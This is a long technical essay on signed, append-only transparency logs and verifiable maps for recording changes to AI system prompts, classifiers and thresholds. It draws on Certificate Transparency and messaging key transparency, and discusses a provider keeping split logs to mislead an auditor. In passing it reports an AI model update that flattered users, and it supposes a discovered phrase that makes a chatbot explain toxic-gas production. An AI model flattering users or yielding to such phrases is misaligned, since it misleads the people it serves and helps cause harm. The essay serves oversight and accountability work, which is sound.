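The rules keep lists in their original order, so Lindholt has to list its tools the same way each time. They also leave text unchanged, even where Unicode allows two encodings of the same accented letter. This is the right choice for system prompts. Anthropic's hidden marker in Claude Code swapped one apostrophe for a nearly identical one, and an encoding that merged look-alike characters would have hidden the swap.

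A name may not appear twice in the same JSON object. Given `{"threshold":0.70,"threshold":0.85}`, some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the log and the server could disagree about what Lindholt had set. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental format for records of individual AI decisions, requires software to reject duplicates before it interprets the file. It also puts a label with the format's version and the type of record in front of the data before hashing. Lindholt's components need labels as well, because a temperature of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.8 would otherwise have the same hash.

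With a separate hash for each component, a reader can see that entry 7 left the prompt unchanged. If Lindholt instead hashed the whole configuration at once, much as Replicate identifies each deployment by one hash, entries 6 and 7 would both show only that something had changed, and Lindholt couldn't prove the value of the threshold without revealing the prompt. A single hash is easy to quote in a safety report, and Lindholt can still get one by hashing the list of component hashes.

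The drawback is that everyone learns which component changed and how often. The IETF, which develops internet standards, recommends decoy hashes in signed documents when the number of hidden fields, or the presence of a particular one, would reveal something. Lindholt could use decoys to conceal that it had added a classifier, but then readers couldn't count its classifiers, a basic fact about a configuration that the log ought to show.

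### Short values and random salts

Suppose Lindholt wants to keep the new threshold private and puts its hash in entry 7 in place of 0.85. A threshold given to two decimals has only 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00. An outsider can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

*RFC 9901*, a standard for signed documents whose fields the holder can reveal one at a time, prevents this by hashing the data together with a random value called a salt. OpenWallet Foundation's *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, the documentation for a program that implements the standard, calls for at least 128 random bits. With a 128-bit salt, the outsider would have to try 101 × 2^128 combinations, or about 3.4 × 10^40. To reveal the threshold, Lindholt sends the salt along with the value.

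Long texts need salts too if people know most of the content. When Anthropic limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, anyone who had the old prompt and guessed the wording of the new line could have found the number from an unsalted hash by trying a few dozen values.

Salting conflicts with the canonical encoding, which is meant to give equal settings equal hashes. If Lindholt drew a fresh salt for every entry, an unchanged threshold would get a new hash each time. It can avoid this by copying the old hash forward and drawing a new salt only when the value changes. If Lindholt later goes back to 0.70, it can reuse the earlier hash, which lets everyone see that it reversed the change, or draw a new salt, which hides the reversal until it reveals both values.

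### Which changes count

Lindholt also needs a rule for when to write an entry. Abraham and Bucknall object that current governance rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without setting clear behavioural thresholds, and propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

The component trigger applies when a provider modifies the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tool access, computation budget or tokenizer. The provider must log the change and disclose it within a fixed period, whatever its effect. The drift trigger applies when the system's behaviour on a large set of prompts shifts by more than a calibrated amount, for example in how reliably it produces a required output format. The provider must then update its documentation. The capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark results past a threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed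 set of safety tests or introduces a new dangerous capability. This trigger leads to a full re-evaluation and possibly a review of the provider's status under the EU's AI Act. The proposal's numerical thresholds are illustrative.

Entry 7 would set off the component trigger, and also the capability trigger if the looser threshold let through many more requests. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could tune its system to the test prompts while its behaviour drifts on other prompts. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret tests, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

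Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators must find out which model, prompt and settings were live that day and who had approved them. Their record is mainly for the organisation and its auditors, whereas Abraham and Bucknall want public disclosure. The two proposals also list different items to record.

| Part of the deployment | Component trigger (Abraham and Bucknall) | Deployment records (Ojewale and colleagues) |
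|---|---|---|
| Weights version | no | yes |
| System prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, tools | yes | yes |
| Sampling defaults | no | yes |
| Routing, computation budget, tokenizer | yes | no |
| Approvals and rollout limits | no | yes |

The component trigger's most important omission is the model weights. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o replaced the weights, so this trigger would not have covered it. A capability trigger based on OpenAI's own evaluations would probably have missed it too, because none of them measured sycophancy. Only the drift trigger could have caught it, and only if its test prompts happened to include the kind of conversation in which the model flattered people.

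The proposal by Ojewale and colleagues has a different kind of gap. They want to record settings that materially affect behaviour, and say the goal is "not to preserve every low-level knob". That is sensible for a bank, but it leaves engineers to judge at the time which settings are material. Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 must have looked like a low-level adjustment, yet it made a routing fault far more common.

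A public log would do better with the component rule, extended to weights and sampling defaults, because deployment software can apply it without anyone judging a change's effect. Drift and capability tests take longer and depend on the choice of prompts. They are more useful for deciding what the evaluations field must contain than whether an entry should exist.

### Full text, later opening and escrow

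If a log entry includes the full text of a prompt, anyone can read the change and test its effect on a model. Publication also exposes the text to competitors and to people looking for ways around its instructions. Because the entry is signed, it is harder for the provider to deny what it claimed to be running.

If Lindholt publishes a salted hash and opens it later, outsiders learn at once that the prompt changed and when. After the opening, they can check that Lindholt hasn't altered the text since publishing the hash. WhatsApp already logs hashes of prompts for Private Processing. Until an entry is opened, however, outsiders can't judge the change, and a provider might never open an embarrassing one. Each entry should therefore include an opening date, so that outsiders can see when a provider misses it. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes a proposed record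 of how a provider handled a single request, with a required field for redactions. Lindholt's entries could list what they withhold in the same way.

Lindholt could also open one component privately for a journalist or researcher, but it can't undo the disclosure. The recipient can pass the text and the salt to anyone, and every later reader can verify them against the log, so Lindholt can't deny that the text is real, as it normally could with a leaked prompt.

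In an escrowed log, Lindholt would publish only the checkpoints and give the full entries to a regulator or auditor. The public could check that the log only grows, but would have to trust the holder about the contents. Spoczynski and colleagues require this kind of access control in Atlas. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that an organisation publish a signed pointer to each private record, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version and file hashes. They would also log each export of the records to show who inspected which evidence and when. Escrow exposes the least to competitors, but a leak at the auditor could expose everything.

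Providers have real reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a prompt that took months of testing, attackers could learn that a filter had just become looser, and a countermeasure like Anthropic's marker for unauthorised resellers works only while the resellers don't know about it. Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to resist disclosure rules because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. These reasons mostly concern the content of a change and seldom justify hiding that one took place. Anthropic and xAI already publish some of their system prompts, which suggests that the text is less valuable to competitors than the case for secrecy implies, and a competitor can't copy a prompt from its salted hash. The security argument is stronger for classifiers, because attackers may try again if they learn only that a threshold has moved. Escrow or a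 delay of some weeks seems reasonable there.

Certificate authorities once made a similar case. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) argued that logging the names of internal servers would give attackers a blueprint, and described a way to log payments.example.com as ?.example.com. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, set out the options for Google's Chromium browser project. He ruled out unrestricted redaction because an entry for \*.?.com would give monitors no way to detect a wrongly issued certificate, and because he feared redaction would become the default. Ben Laurie replied with a suggestion to let domain owners set the limits on redaction, because they could spot entries for their own domains that hid too much.

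Chrome's developers announced in *Name Redaction* (2016) that redacted entries would not meet the browser's policy, though they did not rule out reconsidering. According to SSLMate's *CT Redaction in Chrome 53*, Symantec offered its customers redaction anyway, and the resulting certificates failed in Chrome. The IETF's working group moved redaction into a separate draft, which has since expired.

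A configuration log is more vulnerable to excessive redaction because no browser can refuse its redacted entries. It also has no outsiders who already know what a redaction hides, which Laurie's suggestion requires.

### A retrieval index that changes every minute

A provider could follow all of these rules and still keep a change out of the log by deciding that what it changed isn't configuration. For example, many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search an index of documents and give the model the relevant passages, so a new document can alter an answer as much as a new line in the prompt. Abraham and Bucknall count retrieval as a component, and Ojewale and colleagues want indexes to be versioned, with changes traceable to a person and a time. But Lindholt's index might take in news every minute.

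The index updates would add 525,600 entries a year, but storage and proof size would remain manageable. The entries' hashes would take up about 17 MB, and an inclusion proof would still need at most 20 hashes. Readers, however, would have trouble finding other changes. If Lindholt made twenty a day, they would be scattered among 1,440 index updates, which would make it easy for a provider to hide a prompt edit.

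Leaving the index out of the log is worse, because an employee who wanted Grok to bring up a political claim could plant a document in the index instead of editing the prompt, and the log would not record the change.

A workable compromise is to treat the rules as configuration and the documents as data. The main log would record changes to the list of sources, the filters, the ranking method and any document that a person adds or removes by hand. A second log would record a hash of the index every minute, and the main log would point to it. Auditors could then check an old copy of the index against its hash, if Lindholt had kept the copy. Someone at Lindholt could still pass off a planted document as routine news, and only an auditor who examined the index would be likely to notice.

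Lindholt still has to draw the line between rules and data, but the log can require it to do so in writing. Every record in Abak's format has a signed field stating what the record covers and what it doesn't. Lindholt could open its log with such a statement and log any later change to it. Abak points out that these statements are only the producer's own claims. Even so, a provider that had signed a statement that its log covered every change to the system prompt would break its word if it added a line like Anthropic's hidden marker without logging it.

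## How soon a change must appear in the log

Entry 7 in Lindholt's log records that the refusal threshold moved to 0.85 at 09:30 UTC on June 16, 2026. Three other times also matter. The product and safety teams decided on the change earlier, say on June 12, and the entry reached the log later, perhaps at 14:00 on June 16. If Lindholt published only a salted hash of the threshold, outsiders learn the value on the opening date, perhaps a month later. Similarly, Apple may publish Private Cloud Compute software images weeks after logging their hashes.

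The most harmful delay is between a change taking effect and entering the log, because the public record doesn't yet show a change that already affects users. Opening an entry late is less harmful, since readers already know that something changed and when. The decision date shows whether the provider could have logged the change in advance. Lindholt had four days, so it has no excuse for logging its change four and a half hours late.

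Certificate Transparency limits only one of these intervals, the merge delay between a log's promise to include an entry and the entry's inclusion. That works for certificates because browsers require the promise before they accept the certificate. Lindholt, however, chooses when to submit its own entries. If it moved the threshold on Tuesday and submitted the entry on Friday, the merge delay could be zero and the record would still be three days late. The deadline for a configuration log therefore has to run from when a change takes effect.

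### Promises that logs failed to keep

Under RFC 6962, the 2013 specification, a log issues a promise to add an entry before adding it, so that certificate authorities don't have to wait while the log's servers agree on the order of entries. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that operators conventionally gave themselves 24 hours to add the entry, and that important logs have missed that deadline several times.

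Google's Aviator log exceeded its 24-hour limit on merge delay in October 2016. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) reports that a few heavy users submitted certificates faster than Aviator could put them in order, and the delay rose over three days from about 1.5 hours to 26.2. Engineers stopped accepting new submissions for several hours to clear the backlog. Ryan Sleevi, of the Chrome team, thought the harm was small because a wrongly issued certificate could have stayed hidden for only 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed. Ben Laurie objected that the rules were impossible to follow, since a flooded log must either fall behind or turn submissions away. Sleevi replied that a log could turn submissions away as long as it stayed available 99% of the time.

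Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. In five, the log merged entries late, and in six, it never merged a certificate it had promised to include. Ayer classes all six as fatal to the log. He recommends that a log return a timestamp only after it has signed and stored a new checkpoint that covers the entry. A flooded log then responds more slowly, and a crash can't make it break a promise to include an entry.

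### Tile-based logs

Newer logs already work this way. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) announced a design that collects submissions and adds them to the tree once a second. The log returns a timestamp only after adding the entry, and the timestamp includes the entry's position in the log. Submitters wait about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most.

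Sunlight avoids the slow agreement between servers by letting a single machine set the order. If that machine fails, the log stops accepting entries and certificate authorities turn to another log. Laurie liked the design but warned that it gave up some reliability. Sunlight also stores the tree as tiles, small files that each hold 256 hashes or entries, so readers can download them from ordinary file storage and the operator needs no database. Aas said that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was spending nearly a million dollars a year on cloud services for its logs. Valsorda estimated that accepting submissions to a Sunlight log would cost less than $5,000 a year. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting entries in its older logs in December 2025, as McPherrin (2025) announced in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*.

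An entry can have a fixed position in a log before anyone outside can see it. *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion on the Chrome team's mailing list, raised the question of whether an operator meets its deadline by signing a checkpoint or only by publishing it, and included a complaint that RFC 6962 doesn't answer this clearly. The question also applies to tile-based logs, because an operator could return a position number and publish the matching tiles later. For a configuration log, "logged" should mean that an outsider can download a checkpoint covering the entry. Otherwise Lindholt could sign a checkpoint at 09:29, keep it private for a week and claim to have been on time.

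Apple allows a merge delay of up to 24 hours for logs of the older type and one minute for tile-based logs. Chrome first proposed ten seconds for tile-based logs in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2024). Joe DeBlasio, who speaks for Chrome's transparency team, favored short delays because they limit how many entries can disappear if a log suddenly stops publishing. Another participant, Adit Sachde, pointed out that monitors check a log at most about once a minute, so a ten-second limit would raise costs for little benefit. Chrome settled on one minute, and DeBlasio (2025) wrote in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that entries should be retrievable in close to real time.

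Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* also requires promises from more than one log. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, a longer-lived one needs three, and the logs must have at least two different operators. At first, one timestamp had to come from a log of the older type. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping that condition.

Google can measure whether operators comply because its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* asks each log to accept certificates from a test authority, the Merge Delay Monitor Root. Google can submit these certificates and time how long they take to appear in the log. Outsiders could not test Lindholt's log this way, because only Lindholt can make the configuration changes it records.

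### An edit that is live for ten hours

An AI provider could follow one of two obvious rules. The first is to log a change before serving it. The deployment software writes the entry, submits it and waits for an inclusion proof, and the servers load only configurations that come with one. The second is to serve the change at once and log it within a fixed window, such as 24 hours.

Suppose someone at Lindholt edits the system prompt in the middle of the night, as happened with Grok. The edit takes effect at 03:00 on Tuesday, and Lindholt reverses it at 13:00. In the table, Lindholt obeys each rule but uses all the time the rule allows.

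| Time | Log before serving | Log within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:59 | log shows the edit | |
| Tuesday 03:00 | edit takes effect | edit takes effect |
| Tuesday 12:59 | log shows the rollback | |
| Tuesday 13:00 | rollback takes effect | rollback takes effect |
| Wednesday 03:00 | | log shows the edit |
| Wednesday 13:00 | | log shows the rollback |

Under the second rule, the log doesn't show the new prompt during the ten hours it is in use or for another fourteen hours afterward. A journalist who hears complaints at noon on Tuesday would find the old prompt in the latest entry and might conclude that nothing had changed. From 03:00 to 13:00 on Wednesday, the log would wrongly show the new prompt as current, although Lindholt had already withdrawn it.

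A change can be live without appearing in the log until the window ends or the change is reverted, whichever comes first. A one-hour window would have left only the first hour of this edit out of public view, but a 50-minute edit could still be reverted before it appeared in the log.

A window also lets the provider see how users react before it writes the log entry. By Tuesday evening Lindholt would know whether anyone had noticed the edit, and it could word the entry accordingly or leave it out. If it had to log first, it would have to describe the change without that knowledge. A provider could still cheat by letting its servers load configurations without a proof, but it would have to disable a safeguard in its own software, and more employees would probably know about it.

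The window also makes it harder to learn anything from a lack of entries. In a reply to Valsorda (2026), *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, John Schanck explained that CRLite, the system that tells Firefox which certificates their issuers have revoked, can show a certificate's revocation status only after the merge window for at least one of its timestamps has closed. He therefore welcomed logs with one-minute limits. With a 24-hour window, nobody could tell from Lindholt's log before noon on Wednesday which prompt was in force at noon on Tuesday.

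The main drawback of logging first is that Lindholt can't change anything while the log is down. *Let's Encrypt Twig Outage* (McPherrin, 2025) describes a tile-based test log that could not accept entries for about 2 hours and 18 minutes because a database service at Amazon had failed. People could still read the log, but a provider that depended on it could not have changed what it was serving. Valsorda calculates that the 99% standard permits about 22 hours of downtime in three months. A single log that just met the standard could therefore block every release for longer than the ten-hour edit lasted. Let's Encrypt runs its production logs in several of Amazon's regions to avoid this kind of failure, and Lindholt would need a similar safeguard.

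### Emergency fixes

Suppose users discover a phrase that makes Lindholt's chatbot explain how to produce a toxic gas from cleaning products. Lindholt wants to block it within minutes by adding a line to the system prompt. Waiting about a second for the log would hardly matter. Approval and safety tests take longer, but the log entry doesn't have to wait for them. It can record that approval is pending and that Lindholt has rerun no evaluations, and a later entry can add the approval and the test results. The waiver that Ojewale and colleagues propose for temporary departures from a control would suit this purpose.

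Secrecy is a better reason for special treatment, since the new line might quote the phrase and teach it to more people. Lindholt can publish a salted hash of the line at once and reveal the text a few weeks later. Attackers would still learn when the prompt changed, to the minute, but this gives away very little. Those who already use the phrase will find that it no longer works as soon as they try it, and others can't recover it from the hash. An emergency can therefore justify a delay in revealing the text, but it rarely justifies a delay in logging the change.

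The exception would be an emergency during a log outage. Lindholt should then be allowed to deploy the fix immediately, as long as it logs the change within, say, an hour of the log's recovery and states the reason. Outsiders need a way to verify the outage. If the log signs a new dated checkpoint every minute, even when nothing has changed, monitors will notice the gap an outage leaves. They can also count how often Lindholt uses the exception, since a provider that labels a third of its changes as emergencies is either running a fragile service or abusing the rule.

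### Rollbacks

A rollback needs its own entry because an append-only log can't drop the entry for the original change. Without a new entry, the log would still show the abandoned configuration as the current one. The rule should cover every configuration used to answer even one request, so that an edit and its reversal are both recorded. If the two were treated as canceling out, the log would omit the ten-hour episode altogether.

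The provider must also record in the entry exactly what it restored. If Lindholt wants to undo the looser threshold and announces a return to entry 6, readers can't tell whether it has also undone entry 8, which raised the computation budget. An entry that lists every component makes this clear by showing the old threshold next to the new budget.

OpenAI took about a day to roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version in April 2025, and during that time the configuration a user got could depend on which server handled the request. A provider should log the start of a slow rollback and add another entry when it finishes.

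Rollbacks are often urgent, and the logging rule can safely be looser for them because the configuration Lindholt wants to return to already has an entry. The servers could accept any configuration from the past few weeks without a new proof, and Lindholt could log the switch within a few minutes. The risk is that Lindholt might switch back and forth between two logged configurations and record the switches late, but outsiders would still know what both configurations were.

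### A thousand changes a day

A provider that made 1,000 changes a day, fifty times Lindholt's rate, would make one about every 86 seconds. In July 2026 Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs and monitors those of others, reported that its Nimbus2026 log was growing by 610,214 entries an hour, or 1,000 about every six seconds. Parcelyard2026h2, a tile-based log, was adding 289,831 entries an hour, or 1,000 about every twelve seconds.

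Storage would not be a problem either. At 20 KB per entry, enough for a fairly long system prompt, a year's 365,000 entries would take up 7.3 GB. Aas puts one six-month section of a Let's Encrypt log at 7 to 10 TB, roughly a thousand times as much.

Busy logs can save bandwidth by publishing a tile only when it has all 256 entries. But at 1,000 changes a day, a tile would take more than six hours to fill, and at Lindholt's twenty a day, it would take almost 13 days. A configuration log therefore has to publish partly filled tiles, which uses little extra bandwidth with so few entries.

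Release engineering, the work of getting changes safely onto the servers, is the harder part. If employees spent five minutes describing each change, 1,000 changes a day would take 83 hours, the work of about ten full-time staff. Software would have to write the entries, and every tool that can alter the system would have to use that software. A tool built to log prompt edits could easily miss an infrastructure change, such as the load-balancing change that worsened Claude's routing fault in August 2025. Even prompt edits can bypass a company's normal process, as the Grok edit did.

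Changes also overlap. If each takes ten minutes to reach all the servers, about seven are in progress at any moment, and some servers will run combinations that match no log entry, such as a new prompt with an old threshold. The provider could release changes one at a time, but at ten minutes each it could make only 144 a day. It could bundle several changes into one release, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell which of them had altered the chatbot's behaviour. Or it could assemble and log each complete configuration in advance, then have every server switch to it as a unit, so that no server runs an unlogged mixture. The third method fits a log best, but a provider whose prompts, classifiers and routers have separate release systems would have to rebuild much of its deployment process to use it.

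## Looking up the configuration in force

Suppose a customer asks Lindholt which refusal threshold its chat app uses. Lindholt sends entry 6, which gives 0.70, with a valid inclusion proof, but entry 7 has since replaced that entry. The proof shows that Lindholt recorded this configuration, but not that it still applies. Entry 6 points back to the previous entry but not forward to the next, so the customer has to read every later entry to rule out a change.

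In any log of changes, the current value is hard to compute without processing the whole history. *Two possible approaches to key transparency* (Bonneau, 2016) gives the examples of a Bitcoin address's balance and a name's current value in NameCoin, a blockchain that records names.

A researcher could still download a year of Lindholt's entries, about 7 MB at a kilobyte each, but a phone that checks the configuration with every answer needs a smaller download.

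### A map with one place for each key

A verifiable map is a dictionary with a root hash. Its operator can prove which value the dictionary stores under a lookup key, or that it stores none. Each of Lindholt's keys would consist of an endpoint, a surface and a region. Under each key, the map would store the hash of the configuration in force and the number of the log entry that set it.

The usual structure for such a map is a sparse Merkle tree. A log places entries in order of arrival, whereas a map places each key according to its hash. The bits of the hash determine the path from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. SHA-256 produces 256 bits, so the tree has 2^256 positions, nearly all of them empty. Software doesn't have to store the empty ones, because in the simplest design all empty subtrees of the same height have the same hash, which it can compute in advance.

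Each key has only one possible position in the map, so an empty position proves that the map holds nothing under that key. A log can't provide a short proof of this kind, because an entry about the chat app could be anywhere in it.

Suppose that positions have only three bits and that Lindholt's eight log entries have left two keys in the map.

| Key | Position | Configuration set by |
|---|---|---|
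| lindholt-chat, chat app, all regions (A) | 010 | entry 8 |
| lindholt-chat, API, all regions (B) | 110 | entry 4 |

```
                    root
                 /        \
            N0                N1
          /    \            /    \
       N00      N01      N10      N11
       / \      / \      / \      / \
     000 001  010 011  100 101  110 111
               A                 B
```

A customer in Germany wants to know the chat app's current threshold. At Lindholt, a regional configuration overrides the one for all regions, so she first has to check whether the EU has its own. The key "lindholt-chat, chat app, EU" hashes to position 101, which is empty. Lindholt proves this by sending N0 and N11. To check the proof, she starts from E0, the known hash of an empty position.

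```
N10  = H(E0 || E0)
N1   = H(N10 || N11)
root = H(N0 || N1)
```

H is SHA-256, with extra bytes to distinguish leaves from inner nodes, as in the log. If the result matches the root that Lindholt signed, there is no separate EU configuration. If Lindholt had stored one at position 101, N10 would have a different value and the result wouldn't match.

She then looks up the configuration for all regions. Lindholt sends the stored value and N1. E1 is the known hash of two empty positions.

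```
A    = H(key || configuration hash || 8)
N01  = H(A || E0)
N0   = H(E1 || N01)
root = H(N0 || N1)
```

This also has to match the signed root. The customer now knows that entry 8 is current, so she fetches it from the log and finds a threshold of 0.85. The two map proofs together contain three hashes, or 96 bytes. With 1,000 keys in the map, a path would pass about ten neighbours that aren't empty, so each proof would take about 320 bytes. If Lindholt served several variants at once, each would need its own key.

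### How each root follows from the one before

An outdated answer can still be verified against an old root, so Lindholt has to sign a new, dated root at regular intervals. Each published version of the map is called an epoch. A journalist who wants to know which configuration was in force last Tuesday at noon can look up the key against the root for that time, if Lindholt can reconstruct the old tree.

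Somebody also has to check that the map changes only as recorded in the log. When entry 8 replaced entry 7, only the leaf for the chat app changed, from A7 to A8. The neighbouring hash N1 therefore has to fit both the old root and the new one.

```
old root = H(H(E1 || H(A7 || E0)) || N1)
new root = H(H(E1 || H(A8 || E0)) || N1)
```

If Lindholt had secretly altered the API's configuration in the same epoch, N1 would have changed and one of the two lines would fail. The checker also reads entry 8 to confirm that A8 contains the right value. Anyone can check the whole history by rebuilding the map from the log's first entry.

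Epoch length matters if the map records only the last value in each epoch, because an edit that Lindholt reversed within the same epoch would never appear in the map. Lindholt makes so few changes that it could start a new epoch with each log entry, in addition to the regularly scheduled epochs.

### From CONIKS to WhatsApp

Verifiable maps of this kind matured in key transparency, a field that protects encrypted messaging. When Bob writes to Alice, his app gets her public key from the messaging company and encrypts the message so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. A dishonest or hacked company could give Bob a public key of its own, read his message and pass it on to Alice, and neither would notice.

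Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) adapted certificate logs to this problem in *CONIKS*. They doubted that ordinary users would find a trustworthy monitor to watch a whole log for them, and messaging companies don't want to publish their users' names. CONIKS instead gives each user one position in a map. Alice's phone checks her position in every epoch, which lasts about an hour, and Bob's phone receives her key with a proof. Each signed root contains a hash of the previous one, so a company that showed Alice and Bob different maps would have to maintain two separate histories forever to avoid detection.

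CONIKS also hides who is in the directory. The company calculates each position with a secret key, in a way that others can verify but can't predict, so nobody can guess names from neighbouring hashes. Lindholt could skip this step because its product names are public.

For a company with about four billion users, Melara and colleagues calculated that a lookup would take 1,216 bytes and that a user's phone would download 17.6 kB a day to monitor the user's key. Checking the chain of signed roots would take another 2.5 kB a day. Their prototype took 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 keys to a directory of 10 million.

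Alice's phone had to check every epoch, however, including those it missed while switched off, so shorter epochs meant more work. Users' positions also stayed the same, which could let others trace when someone changed keys. Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh, in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, proposed keeping every version of a key in one set, with each version at its own position under a label such as "Alice | 1" or "Alice | 2". A second set lists out-of-date versions. When Bob asks for Alice's key, the server proves that the version it returns is in the first set and not in the second. Additional markers keep the server from inventing a higher version number. Alice's checking work then grows with the number of her key changes rather than the number of epochs.

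The guarantee also requires at least one honest auditor to check each update, so that the server can't delete an old version. In experiments with the design published in *SEEMless*, Chase, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) found that key changes could easily take effect in less than a minute, compared with the hour earlier work had proposed.

The next obstacle was storage, because SEEMless kept every past state of its trees. Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2023), in *Parakeet*, wrote the epoch of insertion into each leaf, so a single tree can reproduce its earlier states. They estimated that, with ten million key updates a day and an epoch every ten minutes, SEEMless would need 21.36 TB in its first year and Parakeet 0.87 TB. In their tests, Parakeet used about 4.5 GB for five million users and handled about 800 updates a second with delays under 3.5 seconds. They estimated that WhatsApp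 needs about 120 updates a second. Adding users in bulk was slower, taking about 19 minutes to add 100,000 users to a directory of 500,000, mostly because of database writes.

Parakeet also lets the server delete old versions. If the server deleted only the record that Alice's tenth key was out of date, it could offer Bob that key as current. Malvai and colleagues therefore have the server mark old entries in one epoch and delete them in a later one, and Alice's phone has to check the marks in between. Lindholt's map is so small that nothing ever needs to be deleted from it.

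*OPTIKS* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler way to show that a version is the latest, which is to prove that the next version number is absent. This makes the set of outdated versions unnecessary and halves the storage. However, the server has to prove every version in a lookup, not only the latest. That takes little work for Alice, who rarely changes her key, but Lindholt's chat app might go through 600 versions a month. Lindholt's log already holds the history, so one position per key, as in CONIKS, would suit it better.

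According to Len and colleagues, WhatsApp built its key transparency system on SEEMless and Parakeet, Apple based iMessage's on CONIKS, and Proton Mail combined ideas from all three. WhatsApp introduced its system in 2023, and *Key Transparency Comes to Messenger* describes a similar one for Messenger. According to Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, WhatsApp publishes each epoch as a counter, the previous root and the current root. Cloudflare, an outside auditor, checks that the counters are consecutive and that no epoch has two different roots. It also recomputes the tree to confirm that the new root follows from the previous one, which takes enough computation that Cloudflare runs it as a separate step. The proofs are public and contain no phone numbers, so anyone can repeat the check.

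### The missing owner

All of these systems depend on Alice to detect a false key. An auditor can see that a new key appeared under her label, but can't tell whether she asked for it. Her phone can check, because it created the real key. The map ensures that Bob sees the same key that her phone checks.

Nobody outside Lindholt knows what the chat app's configuration should be. A false log entry therefore carries over to the map, and everyone who looks up the chat app gets the same wrong answer. Len and colleagues address a related problem in messaging, where people who abandon their accounts stop monitoring their keys. OPTIKS keeps a permanent list of retired accounts so that the messaging company can't impersonate their former owners. Lindholt could freeze the configuration of a retired snapshot in the same way, but the chat app's configuration is supposed to change.

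An enterprise customer could take Alice's role for the configuration it uses. Suppose a bank has a contract for lindholt-chat-0512. A snapshot name fixes only the weights, so the contract would have to include a hash of the whole configuration, including the prompt, the threshold and the defaults. The bank's software could then look up its key in every epoch and raise an alarm if the value differed from the one in the contract.

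Melara and colleagues offer users a choice of two rules that would suit the bank too. By default, the messaging company can replace Alice's key without her signature, in case she loses her phone. She will notice a change she didn't request, but can't prove that she didn't request it. Under the strict rule, other people's apps reject a new key unless her old key signed it, but she can't recover her account if she loses the old key. If the bank had to sign every change, Lindholt couldn't later claim falsely that the bank had agreed to a looser threshold. But Lindholt would have to wait for the bank's signature before blocking a newly discovered dangerous phrase, unless the contract made an exception for emergencies.

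Other people know what part of a configuration should be. The developer of an open model can hash the weights it released, so OpenAI could monitor the entries of every company that hosts gpt-oss-120b and notice any that recorded a compressed version. An outside evaluator knows which configuration it tested and can see when the provider replaces it. Lindholt's security team knows which changes the company approved, so it would be the first to recognise an entry like the one the unauthorised edit to Grok should have produced.

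Even these owners are in a weaker position than Alice, because Lindholt's servers can answer questions without using the map. Bob's phone encrypts with the key it finds in the directory, so a company that wants to read his messages has to put a false key where Alice can see it. But Lindholt could leave the agreed hash in the map and serve the bank another configuration, and the bank's software would report no change. The bank would catch a breach of contract if Lindholt had recorded it, or if an employee had made the change through software that adds entries to the map automatically.

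An ordinary user of the chat app has no contract and no expected value to compare. The map still gives her one public claim about the configuration behind her answers, as long as everyone sees the same root. If Lindholt records 0.85 and a single researcher finds good evidence that the classifier runs at 0.95, Lindholt can't reply that the researcher looked up a different configuration from everyone else.

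## Split views, gossip and witnesses

In a split view, also called a split-world attack or partitioning attack, a log shows different people different histories. This differs from serving different configurations to different users, which a provider may have good reasons to do and can record in a single log.

### Two logs under one key

Lindholt's business customers have complained about needless refusals, so the company wants them to see entry 7, which raised the threshold to 0.85. It does not want to discuss that entry with the auditor who reviews its safety measures, so it keeps a second log for the auditor. This log has the same first six entries, followed directly by the increase in the computation budget. Every entry lists all components, so Lindholt also has to write 0.70 in the budget entry's threshold field and change the previous entry's hash recorded there.

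| Log size | Latest entry in the customers' log | Latest entry in the auditor's log |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | system prompt edited, threshold 0.70 | the same |
| 7 | threshold moved to 0.85 | budget raised, threshold 0.70 |
| 8 | budget raised, threshold 0.85 | the next change, threshold 0.70 |

If X7 is the leaf for the auditor's version of the seventh entry, Lindholt signs these two roots (H is SHA-256 with the byte that marks an inner node):

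```
customers' root at size 7 = H(N1-4 || H(N5-6 || L7))
auditor's root at size 7  = H(N1-4 || H(N5-6 || X7))
```

Each log passes every test on its own. Lindholt can prove to customers that entry 7 is in their log, and to the auditor that her log extends the six-entry log she saw a week earlier. The deception can be detected only when someone compares the two size-7 checkpoints and finds different roots signed with the same key. The comparison can happen much later, because L7 affects every later root in the customers' log. To avoid detection, Lindholt has to keep the two logs apart for as long as it runs them.

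The parties may hold checkpoints of different sizes. If a customer has one for size 8 and the auditor has one for size 7, they can ask Lindholt for a consistency proof, which it can't produce. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues point out in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) that the log will then send an invalid proof or not answer, and neither is hard evidence of cheating. A server can fail to answer for innocent reasons, and logs don't sign their proofs.

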